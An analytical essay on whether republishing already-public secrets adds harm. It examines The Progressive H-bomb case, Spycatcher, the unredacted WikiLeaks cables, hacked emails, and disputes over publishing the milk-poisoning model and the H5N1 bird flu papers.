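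Morland was also learning about the bomb from the case. Someone anonymously mailed him a newspaper clipping with a diagram better than his in some respects, and he took a correction from the report on the library shelf. The experts made so much of one detail that he began to suspect it mattered more than he had thought. He later concluded that much of what the government had tried to suppress was wrong, and the magazine printed a full page of his corrections a month after the article.

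The case ended because of Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. The first design that the Department of Energy classified would win. In August, Hansen sent a senator a long letter with his own account of how the bomb worked. The department classified the letter, and the government got a court order to stop a Berkeley newspaper from printing it. On 16 September another paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it. The government then dropped its case against *The Progressive*, saying that Hansen's letter had revealed the secret. The magazine published Morland's article unaltered in its November issue. The Justice Department looked into criminal charges but announced a year later that it would not prosecute anyone.

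The government's explanation is hard to reconcile with its earlier position. It had argued that an official report containing all three concepts did not put the secret in the public domain. Now it said that an amateur's letter had done so, although according to Morland the letter contained several obvious errors. This position was not quite absurd, since a newspaper reaches more people than a library shelf. But the historian Alex Wellerstein (2008), in *From classified to commonplace*, says that the government backed down when it looked as if it might lose, and so avoided a ruling on whether private citizens' ideas can be born secret. Its withdrawal is therefore poor evidence of how much more harm the article could have done after Hansen's letter was published.

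### Whether putting the pieces together adds danger

During the case, two physicists argued about this question in private letters, which Morland (2002) published as *The 1979 Bethe-Kidder Correspondence*. Hans Bethe, an eminent physicist, had sworn a statement for the government. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory in California, supported the magazine. He sent Bethe several published articles which he said already gave the secret away.

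Bethe took the articles one at a time and found that none of them gave away the idea alone. He thought a reader might get it by putting two of them together, but would have to be very astute, and that the most creative scientists did not read much. Kidder replied that he and Bethe agreed about what each article contained but disagreed about whether anyone would collect them in one place and what that person could then deduce. He argued that a country that seriously wanted a hydrogen bomb would appoint a competent team, which would search the literature systematically. He saw no chance that the team would miss these articles or fail to understand them side by side.

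Bethe accepted that this was the source of the disagreement, and that some governments would set up such a team. But he worried about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose competent scientists might not find the main idea on their own. He pointed out that France had badly wanted a hydrogen bomb and had excellent scientists, but took about ten years to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb test. He called the earlier disclosures "a slow leak rather than a blow-out." Kidder answered that technical or political problems could also have held France back, and that the French did not have the articles of the 1970s to read.

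Bethe also feared that the article would persuade governments that they could build a hydrogen bomb, and that some that had decided against nuclear weapons might change their minds. Kidder thought that the need for test explosions would deter them much more than ignorance did, since the rest of the world would notice the tests and might respond with sanctions or an attack. In any case, he said, the US government had already told the world, with much fanfare, that an amateur had found the secret.

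The correspondence ends with a handwritten note from Bethe. He still disagreed about the French, but wrote that Kidder was right about two of the exhibits, a science magazine's report and the encyclopedia article. Kidder believes Bethe was conceding that these had already put the secret in the public domain. But Bethe may have been accepting only the narrow points in Kidder's previous letter: that the magazine's report referred readers to a more explicit paper, and that the government's own rules classified what the encyclopedia's drawings showed. He could have accepted both without accepting that the whole secret was out.

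Assembling public claims in one place adds danger because readers no longer have to pick out the true and relevant ones themselves. How much danger it adds depends on the readers. Kidder's competent team would have saved perhaps a few months. A weaker team might have saved years, but it would also have had more trouble building a hydrogen bomb, which requires a working atomic bomb first. So assembling the claims could probably have helped only a few countries.

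There is little evidence that the article helped anyone. Wellerstein observes that no country without hydrogen bombs in 1979 acquired them during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. India claimed to have tested one in 1998, and North Korea made a similar claim in 2017, by which time explanations of the design were commonplace. This record counts against the fear that the article would soon help several countries build a bomb. It doesn't rule out that the article saved some programme a year of work, because weapons programmes seldom disclose their sources.

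There is also little evidence that publishing the article did any good. Wellerstein reports that many of Morland's allies against nuclear weapons thought the disclosure rash and unhelpful, and that a former arms control official said it had increased neither public scrutiny nor pressure for disarmament. Morland credits free speech by activists with driving contractors out of the weapons factories within a few years, but activists could presumably have protested there without knowing how the bomb worked. The article did help to show that information was not the main obstacle to building the bomb. On the whole, the government's proposal to remove the technical details looks reasonable, and the magazine would have lost little by accepting it.

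### Spycatcher

Peter Wright worked for MI5, Britain's domestic security service, from 1955 to 1976. In his memoirs, *Spycatcher*, he wrote that MI5 had burgled and bugged embassies and plotted against a Labour government, and that one of its former heads had been a Soviet agent. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), records that part of the material had appeared in earlier books, and that Wright had given a long television interview in 1984. The government had done little about the books or the interview, but in 1985 it sued in Australia, where Wright lived, to stop the memoirs. It objected to the whole book and declined to say which passages would harm national security.

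In June 1986 two British newspapers, the *Observer* and the *Guardian*, described some of the allegations. Much of this had also appeared elsewhere, but the government obtained temporary injunctions against both papers. The judge who confirmed the injunctions in July said that the government objected mainly to the source of the allegations, a former member of MI5. In a lecture on the case, Williams says the government believed that Wright's position gave old stories "a special ring of authenticity." The government also feared that friendly countries would stop trusting MI5 and that other former officers would write memoirs.

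On 12 July 1987 the *Sunday Times* printed an extract from *Spycatcher*, two days before the book went on sale in the United States. It became a bestseller, and British travellers brought copies home. The government thought an import ban would not work, so it did not try to stop them. In *Her Majesty's Attorney General v. Guardian Newspapers Limited and Others* (1987), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still kept the injunctions in force by three votes to two. The law of contempt extended them to the rest of the British media. British newspapers were barred from printing extracts for over a year, although people in Britain could own the book.

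After a full trial and an appeal, the House of Lords refused permanent injunctions in October 1988. In *A.-G. v. Guardian Newspapers (No. 2)* (1990), the Lords held that people who receive information they know to be confidential generally have a duty to keep it so. The duty ends if the information becomes available to the general public, and a stronger public interest in disclosure can outweigh the duty. A government that wants to suppress its secrets must also show that disclosure has damaged the public interest or is likely to. Worldwide publication had ended the book's secrecy, and anyone who wanted a copy could get one, so further publication could do no more damage. According to Hansard (1988), the Attorney General told Parliament that the government had lost only because the book had been widely published abroad.

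The Lords did, however, order the *Sunday Times* to hand over its profits from the first extract. They did not accept that the book's imminent publication in America justified printing it. The paper was much like the website that publishes on Monday because a rival will publish on Tuesday. Its extract may have made very little difference to what foreign spies knew once the book came out two days later, but letting it keep the money would have rewarded newspapers for racing to publish secrets. One judge, Lord Griffiths, would also have stopped the paper from printing further extracts.

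The European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction by date. It accepted the injunctions up to 30 July 1987 by fourteen votes to ten, but decided unanimously that keeping them after that, when the book was already on sale in America, had violated the newspapers' freedom of expression. By then the injunctions could only protect MI5's reputation and discourage other officers from writing memoirs, which the court did not think enough to justify them. Statewatch's *Freedom of expression* (1992) notes that the court did not rule out all bans before publication, but said they need very careful scrutiny. The court also observed that even a short delay can make news worthless. The British government had to pay each of three newspapers about $180,000 in costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newspapers Upheld in Spy Memoir Case* (1991).

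Much of the apparent disagreement between the Lords and Judge Warren about secrets already out comes from the facts of their cases. The two reports in Warren's case were in a library, and he did not know who had read them. Spycatcher was a bestseller, so any foreign intelligence service interested in MI5 could have bought a copy. The Lords also required the government to show damage, whereas Warren, with nuclear war in mind, resolved the doubt against the publisher.

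### Harm that each publication renews

In 2016 the UK Supreme Court, which had replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, reached a different result in *PJS v News Group Newspapers*. PJS, a married entertainer with young children, obtained an injunction in January to stop a Sunday newspaper from reporting his sexual encounters outside the marriage. In April an American magazine named him, and then a Scottish newspaper and many websites did too. The Court of Appeal decided to lift the injunction because much of the harm had already happened, but the Supreme Court voted four to one to restore it until trial.

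The majority reasoned that privacy law protects people from intrusion as well as from the loss of a secret. Front-page stories in England would bring fresh distress to PJS, his partner and eventually their children, even if most readers had already seen his name online. The majority also saw no real public interest in the story. Lord Neuberger said the claim would have faced substantial difficulties if it had rested on confidentiality alone, as the *Spycatcher* claim did. Lord Toulson, who dissented, thought the story had spread so far that the injunction no longer served much purpose.

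Repeating a secret makes no difference once the people it was meant to be kept from know it. But an intrusion into someone's privacy can hurt them each time, even if the audience already knows the details, so an injunction that works in only one country can still spare them a good deal of distress.

Dangerous technical knowledge is more like a secret that can be revealed to each person only once. A weapons scientist who reads the same design twice is no more dangerous than after reading it once. But people who don't have the design, or don't understand it, can still learn something from the next copy. The ruling on *Spycatcher* is therefore a good precedent for republishing technical material only when the people who might misuse it resemble intelligence services, which know that the material exists and have the means to get it and understand it. It is a poor precedent when those people are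 unskilled and have never heard of the material. The attention hazard can also recur, but only because publicity reaches new people.

Some leaks contain both kinds of material. A stolen file might describe a spy agency's methods and also the private lives of its staff. Within a week of the leak, the methods may no longer be worth keeping secret, but reprinting the private details can still hurt the staff years later.

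## WikiLeaks: the unredacted cables and the CIA hacking files

In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables, the reports that American embassies send to Washington. Manning gave them to WikiLeaks, a website Julian Assange had founded to publish leaked documents, along with several hundred thousand military reports from Afghanistan and Iraq. Many of the cables named journalists, religious leaders and dissidents who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence and would be in danger if their governments found out.

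The most dangerous details in the cables were names, which an editor could usually cut without losing the story. The *Progressive* article, by contrast, would have lost much of its technical content without the secret design. WikiLeaks and several newspapers published redacted cables for nine months. WikiLeaks then published all the cables unredacted, and its lawyers later argued that the names were already public.

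### How the full file got out

Vanessa Baraitser, an English district judge, set out the events in detail in *The Government of the United States of America v Julian Paul Assange* (2021), her ruling on an American request to extradite Assange. In the summer of 2010 Assange shared the cables with David Leigh, a *Guardian* journalist, by putting an encrypted file on the WikiLeaks site and giving Leigh the passphrase. On 28 November WikiLeaks and its partner newspapers began publishing redacted cables. John Goetz, who worked on them with *Der Spiegel*, testified that State Department officials told the magazine which documents worried them, and that WikiLeaks made the redactions the officials wanted.

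Soon afterwards somebody flooded the WikiLeaks site with traffic to knock it offline, and WikiLeaks asked supporters to host copies. According to Christian Grothoff, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Assange, some of these mirrors included the encrypted file, probably by accident. On 1 February 2011 Leigh published a book that, according to Grothoff, disclosed the passphrase. Leigh says he had always been told that the passphrase was temporary, but nobody could change it on copies that other people already held.

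The encrypted file and its key were both public for almost seven months, and there is no record of anyone releasing the full set of cables in that time. Grothoff thought WikiLeaks could only distract people and stall, because a warning might have helped the file spread. This is good evidence that people often don't obtain information that is available to them.

On 25 August a German weekly, *Der Freitag*, reported that the file was on the internet and that the passphrase could be found too. Assange had telephoned its publisher beforehand because he feared for the informants, and he then tried urgently to alert the State Department. The last stage took little more than a day:

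| Time (GMT where known) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, about 22:00 | Nigel Parry, a blogger, tweets that Leigh's book contains the passphrase |
| 31 August, 22:27 | WikiLeaks tweets that a *Guardian* journalist has revealed it |
| 31 August, 23:44 | WikiLeaks directs its followers to the book and asks them to vote on a full release |
| 1 September, 11:23 | A user posts the decrypted cables on a file-sharing site, the earliest posting Grothoff could confirm |
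| 1 September, hour unknown | Cryptome, a website known for publishing leaked documents, posts the unredacted cables |
| 2 September, 01:20 | WikiLeaks publishes all the cables unredacted, and soon offers searchable versions |

Parry wrote that somebody had already uploaded the cables shortly before midnight on 31 August, but Grothoff found no trace of this.

### Whether WikiLeaks only repeated what was out

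The *Guardian*, the *New York Times*, *El País*, *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde* jointly condemned the full release. They had agreed to work with WikiLeaks on the basis that they would edit and clear every cable together, and said they could not defend "the needless publication of the complete data."

Assange's lawyers replied that WikiLeaks had made extraordinary efforts to redact the cables, that Cryptome and others had published the full set first, and that nobody had come to harm. The US government answered that WikiLeaks was a famous site with a global audience. It also alleged that Assange had published so that others would not scoop him.

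The lawyers had a good point about foreign intelligence services, since any service following the story could have had the file on 1 September. Grothoff concluded from an internal American report that US officials had used the passphrase to decrypt a copy at seven that morning, so a competent government did not need WikiLeaks, or even Cryptome, to publish anything.

The point is weaker as an account of how the cables got out. WikiLeaks had asked for the mirrors, and it directed its followers to the passphrase more than eleven hours before the first confirmed posting. Parry had tweeted first, but WikiLeaks had far more readers. So WikiLeaks may have helped cause the copying that its lawyers later relied on. This looks like one of Glover's spirals, in which each person's act makes others more likely to do the same.

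WikiLeaks had also published about 134,000 cables between 23 and 30 August, before Cryptome published anything. The US government said that many were classified and that some named people whom diplomats had marked "strictly protect." Grothoff compared the numbers country by country and concluded that the whole batch was unclassified, but he could not say whether it contained such names. The *New York Times* found some such names in a sample it examined at the time. Even if Grothoff was right, an unclassified cable can name somebody who is in danger.

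Baraitser did not decide whether the earlier postings excused WikiLeaks. She understood American law to require proof that the disclosures were potentially damaging to US military security. Earlier publication would be relevant to that, and a jury would have to decide whether WikiLeaks had still caused damage.

She noted in passing that the British government had rejected a defence of prior publication when it planned the Official Secrets Act 1989. The government gave the example of a list of public figures' addresses, which might catch a terrorist group's attention more readily than the same addresses scattered across earlier publications. It added that a second disclosure would not be an offence if it was unlikely to do further harm. Likely further harm seems the right test, but the example does not fit WikiLeaks very well, because Cryptome had already posted the whole archive in one place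 and WikiLeaks mostly brought it to a wider audience.

Baraitser objected more firmly to the claim that Assange had acted as a responsible journalist, saying that accepting it would let him sacrifice the safety of a few people in the name of free speech while "knowing nothing of their circumstances". She held that prosecuting someone for disclosing informants' names could be compatible with freedom of expression. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *USA v Assange summary* (2021), she decided every issue but one for the United States, refusing extradition because she believed harsh prison conditions would drive Assange to suicide. One critic told CPJ, a press freedom group, that her reasoning was like "holding a gun to the head of investigative journalism."

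No jury ever considered whether Assange was entitled to publish what Cryptome had already posted, because in June 2024 he pleaded guilty to conspiring with Manning to obtain and disclose classified documents. He entered the plea on the Pacific island of Saipan, a US territory. The U.S. Department of Justice's *WikiLeaks Founder Pleads Guilty and Is Sentenced* (2024) reports that the court sentenced him to the 62 months he had already spent in a British prison. According to The Nightly, when the judge asked what he had done, Assange said that as a journalist he had encouraged his source to provide information that was said to be classified. His answer describes how he got the documents from Manning and has little bearing on whether he was entitled to republish them.

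TribLive reports that the deal also required Assange to destroy classified information given to WikiLeaks. That could matter for documents WikiLeaks never published, but it would make little difference for the cables, which had been online for almost thirteen years. The authorities seem to have been less concerned about the other copies. John Young, who runs Cryptome, said in 2020 that no US law enforcement agency had asked him to remove the cables or told him that publishing them was illegal. Officials may have thought that only a large audience mattered, or they may have been more interested in how Assange had obtained the documents.

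### What happened to the people named

American officials told the English court that the disclosures had put well over a hundred people at risk and that about fifty had sought and received help. Some had to flee their countries with their families, and some lost their jobs or had their assets frozen by the governments they fled. Others were arrested or investigated, and a few disappeared, though the US government admitted it could not prove that WikiLeaks was the cause.

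There is less evidence of deaths. Brigadier General Robert Carr, who led the Pentagon's review of the damage, testified at Manning's court martial that the Taliban claimed to have killed an informant whom WikiLeaks had exposed. The journalist Patrick Cockburn told the English court that Carr admitted under cross-examination that the dead man's name was not in the documents. The Courier reports that Judge Ramona Manglona said at the 2024 plea hearing that the government had indicated there was "no personal victim," from which she inferred that the disclosures had caused no known physical injury. When the Department of Justice announced the plea, it said Assange had created "a grave and imminent risk to human life."

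These statements can both be true, since about fifty people were given help, some of them to move abroad, to keep them from being hurt. But the lack of known deaths counts against the more alarming estimates. If a hundred people had each faced an independent 5% chance of being killed, even after receiving help, the chance that all of them survived would be about 0.6%. This argument assumes that somebody would have noticed and reported a death, which is doubtful for people who disappeared.

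Much of the evidence also concerns earlier releases. The Taliban told the *New York Times* in July 2010 that they were studying the Afghan military reports to find spies, but WikiLeaks had not republished those reports from anyone else. When American forces raided Osama bin Laden's house in May 2011, they found that he had obtained cables from the WikiLeaks site. This shows that America's enemies read WikiLeaks, but the raid took place four months before the full release in September, so it is not evidence that the full release helped them.

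The timing of a threat in Zimbabwe fits better. Aftergood (2011), in *When Does Public Disclosure Make Secrecy Moot?*, recounts that in November 2011 a Zimbabwean politician compared officials named in the cables to lice and said they would be dealt with at an appropriate time. The politician presumably did not care which website had exposed them, and all this evidence has the same problem. Showing that the second publication did further harm would require finding a person whose enemies learned the name from WikiLeaks and would not have learned it from an earlier copy. Nobody seems to have produced such a case, but one would be very hard to find even if it existed.

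### What redaction could still do

Keeping the names out after 1 September would not have hidden them from a government that had downloaded the full file, but it could still have helped people whose enemies were less capable or less interested. A local police chief or a suspicious employer might search for a name on a website that was in the news, but would be much less likely to download an archive of 250,000 documents from an obscure one. Grothoff did not agree that the WikiLeaks version was easier to search than earlier copies, but accepted that it made the cables more visible.

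Redaction would also have given more time to the American officials who were trying to find and warn the people at risk. The officials could not locate some of these people, and they decided not to warn others because contacting them might draw attention to their links with the United States. People in the second group had little protection except obscurity, so each additional reader of the cables increased their risk.

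The *New York Times* had already followed this approach with the military reports. It cut the names of ordinary citizens, local officials and activists from its articles, and it declined to link to the WikiLeaks archive because it feared, rightly, that the archive contained informants' names. Its editors knew that readers could find the archive without their help, but they thought they still had a duty to take care in their own work.

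Redaction was slow, and Goetz thought the work on the cables would take another year. According to WikiLeaks, the leaked file held about 100,000 classified cables that nobody had published before the end of August, and waiting for edited versions would have kept most readers from learning what was in them. Redacting by machine was a possible compromise. WikiLeaks had tried this with some 400,000 reports from Iraq, far too many to edit by hand. Iraq Body Count, a group that records civilian deaths, supplied a program that removed every word not in an English dictionary. This would delete most Iraqi names, though presumably not one spelled like an English word.

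John Sloboda, one of the group's founders, said the reports revealed an estimated 15,000 civilian deaths that nobody outside the military had known about. Most of this benefit should have survived redaction, since a report can record that somebody died at a checkpoint without naming the villager who told the soldiers about it. But people checked only a sample of the program's results, and Sloboda learned in court that the published reports were said to contain sources' names. Baraitser recorded as undisputed that WikiLeaks had published the reports unredacted, which is hard to reconcile with Sloboda's account. In any case, a publisher who relies on a program to redact documents needs to check carefully for what it misses.

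The most valuable cables rarely depended on the informants' names either. The CIA mistook Khaled el-Masri, who had lived in Germany for almost twenty years, for someone else and flew him to secret detention. Cables showed that American diplomats had pressed Germany and Spain not to pursue the agents responsible, and el-Masri used WikiLeaks material in his successful case at the European Court of Human Rights. Those cables mattered because they revealed officials' conduct, which an editor could still have published after removing every confidential source.

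### When confirmation is the new harm

The US government treats a leaked document as secret even when anyone can read it. In 2011 the American Civil Liberties Union asked the State Department for 23 of the leaked cables under the Freedom of Information Act. The department released 11 with redactions and withheld the other 12, though all 23 were online in full.

American courts have generally accepted this practice. Aftergood cites a 1983 ruling, *Afshar v. Department of State*, which held that officially acknowledging something already public can itself be damaging new information. In *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), a court set three conditions for forcing the government to release information because it is already public. The earlier disclosure must be as specific as the information requested and must match it. It must also have been official and documented, a condition that a leak can never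 meet.

The reasoning is sound for reports that people may doubt until an official confirms them, such as those about the secret prison in the Zubaydah case. Aftergood argues that the cables were different because WikiLeaks had published the actual documents and nobody doubted that they were genuine. The Zimbabwean politician made his threat without waiting for Washington to confirm the cables.

In 1975, another court allowed in *Alfred A. Knopf v. Colby* that information might be so widely circulated and believed that confirmation "would add nothing to its weight." But it did not say how to recognise such a case, and it warned that judges would have trouble doing so.

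Aftergood seems right about the 23 cables, since official confirmation could have added very little. The department's position still has some merit, because a foreign government may be able to ignore an embarrassing leak but not an official admission. Yet the redacted versions may have revealed more than a plain confirmation would have, because anyone could compare them with the text online and see which passages the department considered sensitive.

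Confirmation also became an issue in a criminal case over CIA leaks. In 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7 and Vault 8, two sets of files on the agency's hacking tools. Prosecutors charged Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, with leaking the files and with disclosing secrets while in jail awaiting trial. He defended himself against the jail charges partly by arguing that the information was already public.

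At a closed hearing on 3 May 2022, Judge Jesse Furman asked prosecutors whether two hypothetical people would be violating the Espionage Act, the main American law against disclosing defence secrets. The first was a member of the public who downloads the files from WikiLeaks and gives them to somebody not authorised to have them. The second was a person who shares a *New York Times* article that reports something from the leak. Furman recalled two months later that the prosecutors had answered yes to the first case and said the second might well be a violation too. emptywheel's *If a Bear Shits in a Sealed CIPA Conference* (2022) reprints his account.

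Furman called this a "very bold, kind of striking proposition," because it would make criminals of hundreds of thousands of people who had shared the newspaper's report. By July he had come to think that sharing public material probably could not support a conviction unless it added something new, such as confirmation that the material was reliable or really came from the CIA. Schulte could supply that confirmation because he had worked there, but somebody who forwards a news article usually can't.

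A prosecutor replied that conduct can meet the definition of the crime even if the First Amendment would prevent a conviction in that case. Furman objected that a reporter who doesn't know whether an article is a crime may decide not to write it. In 2024 he ordered the release of redacted transcripts of the closed hearing because the public had a qualified right to see them, emptywheel reported.

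Furman's rule works well for criminal law, because ordinary people can usually tell whether they have inside knowledge, but it is too narrow as a guide to further harm. Someone who gathers scattered home addresses into one list confirms none of them, but the list may still help an attacker. Confirmation matters even less with hacking tools, because people can test a program by running it. An outsider who made a leaked tool much easier to use could do more damage than an insider who vouched for it.

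In the case of Daniel Hale, whom prosecutors accused of leaking classified information, the government instead emphasised how widely leaks spread. When Hale asked a court in 2019 to dismiss the charges, the government replied that a spy typically gives secrets to one country, whereas a leaker gives them to the whole world (Aftergood, 2019, *Leakers May Be Worse Than Spies, Gov't Says*). Its lawyers wrote that such wide distribution "may actually amplify the potential damage." The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supported Hale's motion, argued that prosecutions had become more common and more severe and were discouraging sources from talking to journalists.

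The government's argument is plausible for some secrets, but it leaves out an advantage of public leaks. When documents appear on the internet, officials know what they have lost and can warn informants or change their methods, whereas a spy's theft can go unnoticed for years. The argument is also much stronger against the first person to publish than against later ones, who can't give foreign governments access they already have.

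### Whether the press should reprint hacked material

In 2016 Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic Party and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and WikiLeaks published tens of thousands of them. Few voters had time to read them. Zelinsky (2017), in *Foreign Cyber Attacks and the American Press*, argues that journalists greatly helped the hackers by finding the interesting emails, explaining them and showing them to millions of people. The *New York Times* itself wrote that every major publication had become "a de facto instrument of Russian intelligence."

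Zelinsky wants journalists to adopt a presumption against publishing hacked material, which they could override for information of paramount importance. Before doing so, they should ask whether the material is interesting mainly because it is private or salacious, whether other sources could tell the public much the same thing, and whether the hackers meant to interfere in an election. He would not apply the presumption to leaks, a term he reserves for disclosures by insiders.

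Zelinsky bases this distinction on *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, a Supreme Court case from 2001. A radio host had broadcast a phone call that someone else had illegally recorded. The government wanted to punish such broadcasts to "dry up the market" for illegal recordings, but the Court protected the host and thought the government could prosecute the people who made the recordings instead. Zelinsky thinks this reasoning also applies to insiders who leak, because the government can usually find and punish them, but not to hackers whom a foreign state protects. He concludes that Congress might be allowed to punish the press for publishing hacked material, but he would rather it didn't, because he fears that censorship would spread and that judges would favour their own political side.

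If hackers steal emails to get press coverage, the coverage rewards them and encourages another theft. That is why it matters whether an employee or a Russian officer took an email, even though the email itself does the same damage either way. A publisher can encourage theft in this way even when everybody has already seen the material, so an estimate of the effects of republishing should include this harm. The harm will be small if the hackers had other aims, or if rival newspapers would run the story anyway.

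Zelinsky accepts that rivals, partisan outlets and social media users are a problem, but he points out that American journalists already hold back some things that they could legally publish and that people can find elsewhere. They almost never name rape victims, although the Supreme Court has upheld their right to publish a name that appears in public court records. Most television networks showed only short clips or still images from ISIS videos, although Fox News put one on its website in full. He also cites a 2016 survey in which almost twice as many people got their online news from major news organisations as from social media. He admits that young people relied more on social media, so this part of his case may be weaker now.

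The Supreme Court seems to have counted on such restraint when it let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Zelinsky cites Patricia Bellia, a legal scholar who studied WikiLeaks as an intermediary between leakers and the public, as observing that three of the justices assumed the press would follow its professional norms. Baraitser worried that people who put documents on the internet have no professional code that obliges them to use judgement. But WikiLeaks did use judgement for nine months, and a book by a professional journalist was part of the reason the unredacted cables got out.

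The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Not publishing newsworthy leaks isn't journalistic integrity, it's timidity* takes nearly the opposite view to Zelinsky. It argues that leaks reveal what powerful people would rather hide, that the US government routinely claims damage to national security without proof, and that such claims are often exaggerated. The Assange case gives this some support, because the government warned of deaths and never proved one. That gives editors good reason to ask officials for evidence before agreeing to hold a story, but not much reason to print an informant's name, which usually tells the public little about what the government did. The five newspapers reported on the cables for months while leaving such names out.

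Zelinsky appeals to journalists' civic duty, but civic duty can also be a reason to publish. He quotes Geoffrey Cowan and others, who wrote in 2006 that editors should publish when they are convinced that keeping information from Americans would do more damage to their democratic society. On this view, the public interest depends on whether people need the information to govern themselves, not on whether they would enjoy reading it.

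Emails that North Korean hackers stole from Sony Pictures in 2014 show how this view could justify reporting some parts of a leak but not others. They revealed that actresses earned less than their male co-stars, and that an executive had called Angelina Jolie "a minimally talented spoiled brat." The pay gap bears on how a large employer treats women, and a newspaper could report it without reprinting any private message, whereas the insult is gossip. Zelinsky's presumption seems too strict, because it would probably keep even the pay gap out of the paper unless an editor thought it was of paramount importance.

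## Biology papers whose dangerous details were already circulating

Scientific papers are harder to redact than diplomatic cables, because other scientists often need the dangerous details to check the result or build on it. Between 2005 and 2016, scientists, journal editors and officials disagreed about what to hold back in three cases: a model of an attack on the American milk supply, two experiments with bird flu, and a toxin that seemed to be new.

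The scientists wanted to publish this research, so none of it leaked in the usual sense. But much of the milk and bird flu work was already known when officials asked for secrecy, so the editors faced nearly the same choice as someone holding a leaked file.

### Poisoned milk

In 2005 Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and his student Yifan Liu modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin, a very potent bacterial poison, into the milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) planned to publish their paper on 25 May, according to BioEd Online's *Bioterror paper gets online*. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, objected that it gave detailed information about doses and weak points in the supply chain, according to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*. He called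 the paper a "road map for terrorists." The journal held it for about four weeks while the two sides talked, then published it on 28 June without substantive changes.

The department had plenty of time to object earlier. Wein told reporters that he had discussed the work with health, White House and homeland security officials the previous autumn, and Fox News' *Terrorists May Target Milk Supply* reports that he then sent the paper to a health official who had asked for it. He heard nothing and assumed there was no problem.

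Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, explained the decision to publish in an editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (2005), arguing that anyone could find all the critical information with a simple web search. Reason's *Bioterrorism* quotes him as saying that the paper had been "widely circulated in preprint form." Journalists had copies, and on 30 May the *New York Times* had printed an article by Wein describing the attack. So the facts used in the model were public, and the model itself was at least partly public.

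The department's spokesman was less worried about the separate facts than about "this information being packaged the way it was," the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. The government had made a similar argument against *The Progressive* in 1979. The argument has some force here, because Wein and Liu had done calculations that a terrorist who found the facts online would still have had to do. How much those calculations would help an attacker depends mostly on whether the attacker could make the toxin.

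The paper assumed that terrorists could make the toxin. In their rejoinder, *"Got Toxic Milk?" Reconsidered*, Milton Leitenberg, a biosecurity scholar, and George Smith, an analyst at GlobalSecurity.org, pointed out that it defended this assumption in little more than a paragraph, with three citations. Wein had written in his newspaper article that a terrorist could follow instructions available on the internet. Leitenberg and Smith had read the instructions and thought they were far less helpful than Wein claimed, because using them would take equipment and experience that terrorist groups did not have. They also thought three of Wein's main assumptions were so uncertain that the true number of casualties could be a billionth of his estimate.

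If Leitenberg and Smith are right, Alberts probably made a reasonable decision for a slightly wrong reason. A web search could supply the numbers in the paper, but neither the search nor the paper could supply the ability to carry out the attack, which is a better reason for thinking the paper was safe to publish. Wein's newspaper article seems harder to defend, because in it he told a huge audience that instructions existed, which readers didn't need to know to understand the danger to the milk supply.

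Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association raised a different objection to Alberts's argument in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006). He complained that these debates tend to end as soon as somebody says terrorists already know everything in the article, and he wanted editors to consider copycats and mentally ill people as well. This repeats the point about skilled and unskilled actors, which is a good one in general.

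Some of Detlefsen's evidence for it is poor. He counts web pages containing both "copycat" and "Columbine," which shows only that people write about the two together. He also cites research by the criminologist Ray Surette, who found that media coverage influences how criminals commit crimes more than whether they want to commit them. That would make copycats a serious worry for carjacking, which takes little skill, but an unskilled person who got the idea of poisoning milk from a newspaper would still have no toxin.

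Officials and the dairy industry had kept information secret that would have made the published paper less frightening. Detlefsen says that unpublished research on milk, some of it from the 1950s, had found that pasteurisation destroyed nearly all of the toxin. Wein had to rely on a published study of other foods, which suggested that the toxin was harder to destroy. According to Leitenberg and Smith, milk processors had also quietly strengthened pasteurisation about a year before the dispute. Alberts learned of improvements like this only when he talked to the health department, and then said that the country might be safer than the paper estimated. The delay was useful in bringing these improvements to light, and they were worth publicising because they could reassure milk drinkers and discourage anyone thinking of poisoning milk.

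More than 500 newspapers around the world eventually covered the story. It's hard to say how much of this the department caused, because Wein's article would have attracted attention anyway. But the request for secrecy gave reporters a second story and showed potential attackers that the government took the idea seriously.

PNAS could have published a redacted version. More than twenty journals had adopted a policy in 2003 that editors should modify or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefits. Redaction would have done little harm, because Wein wanted to educate the public so that people would press policymakers to act, and they didn't need to know the exact weak points in the supply chain to do that. But the benefit would also have been small, because redaction would have kept the details only from people who read the journal and couldn't get the preprint, and few of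 them could have made the toxin.

### Bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people and often kills them, but does not spread easily between people. By 2018 the World Health Organization had counted 860 laboratory-confirmed human cases since 2003, 454 of them fatal. The true death rate is probably lower, because people with mild infections often don't get tested.

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that he had made the virus contagious among mammals. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he called the experiment "stupid" and its result "very bad news," and said this was probably one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make. Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion by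 a different method and submitted his to *Nature*.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, then reviewed both papers. By then the public knew such a virus was possible, but the details of how to make it were still mostly private.

The board wanted the findings published without the dangerous details, so it advised the health department to ask for redacted versions of the papers. Lewis and colleagues oversimplify this when they write that the board recommended against publication. A government press statement said that the papers should leave out key details so that "those who would seek to do harm" could not repeat the experiments. The board's chair said it did not intend to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them. Michael Imperiale, one of the board's first members, also recalls in a National Academies publication that the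 board advised withholding the information about mutations.

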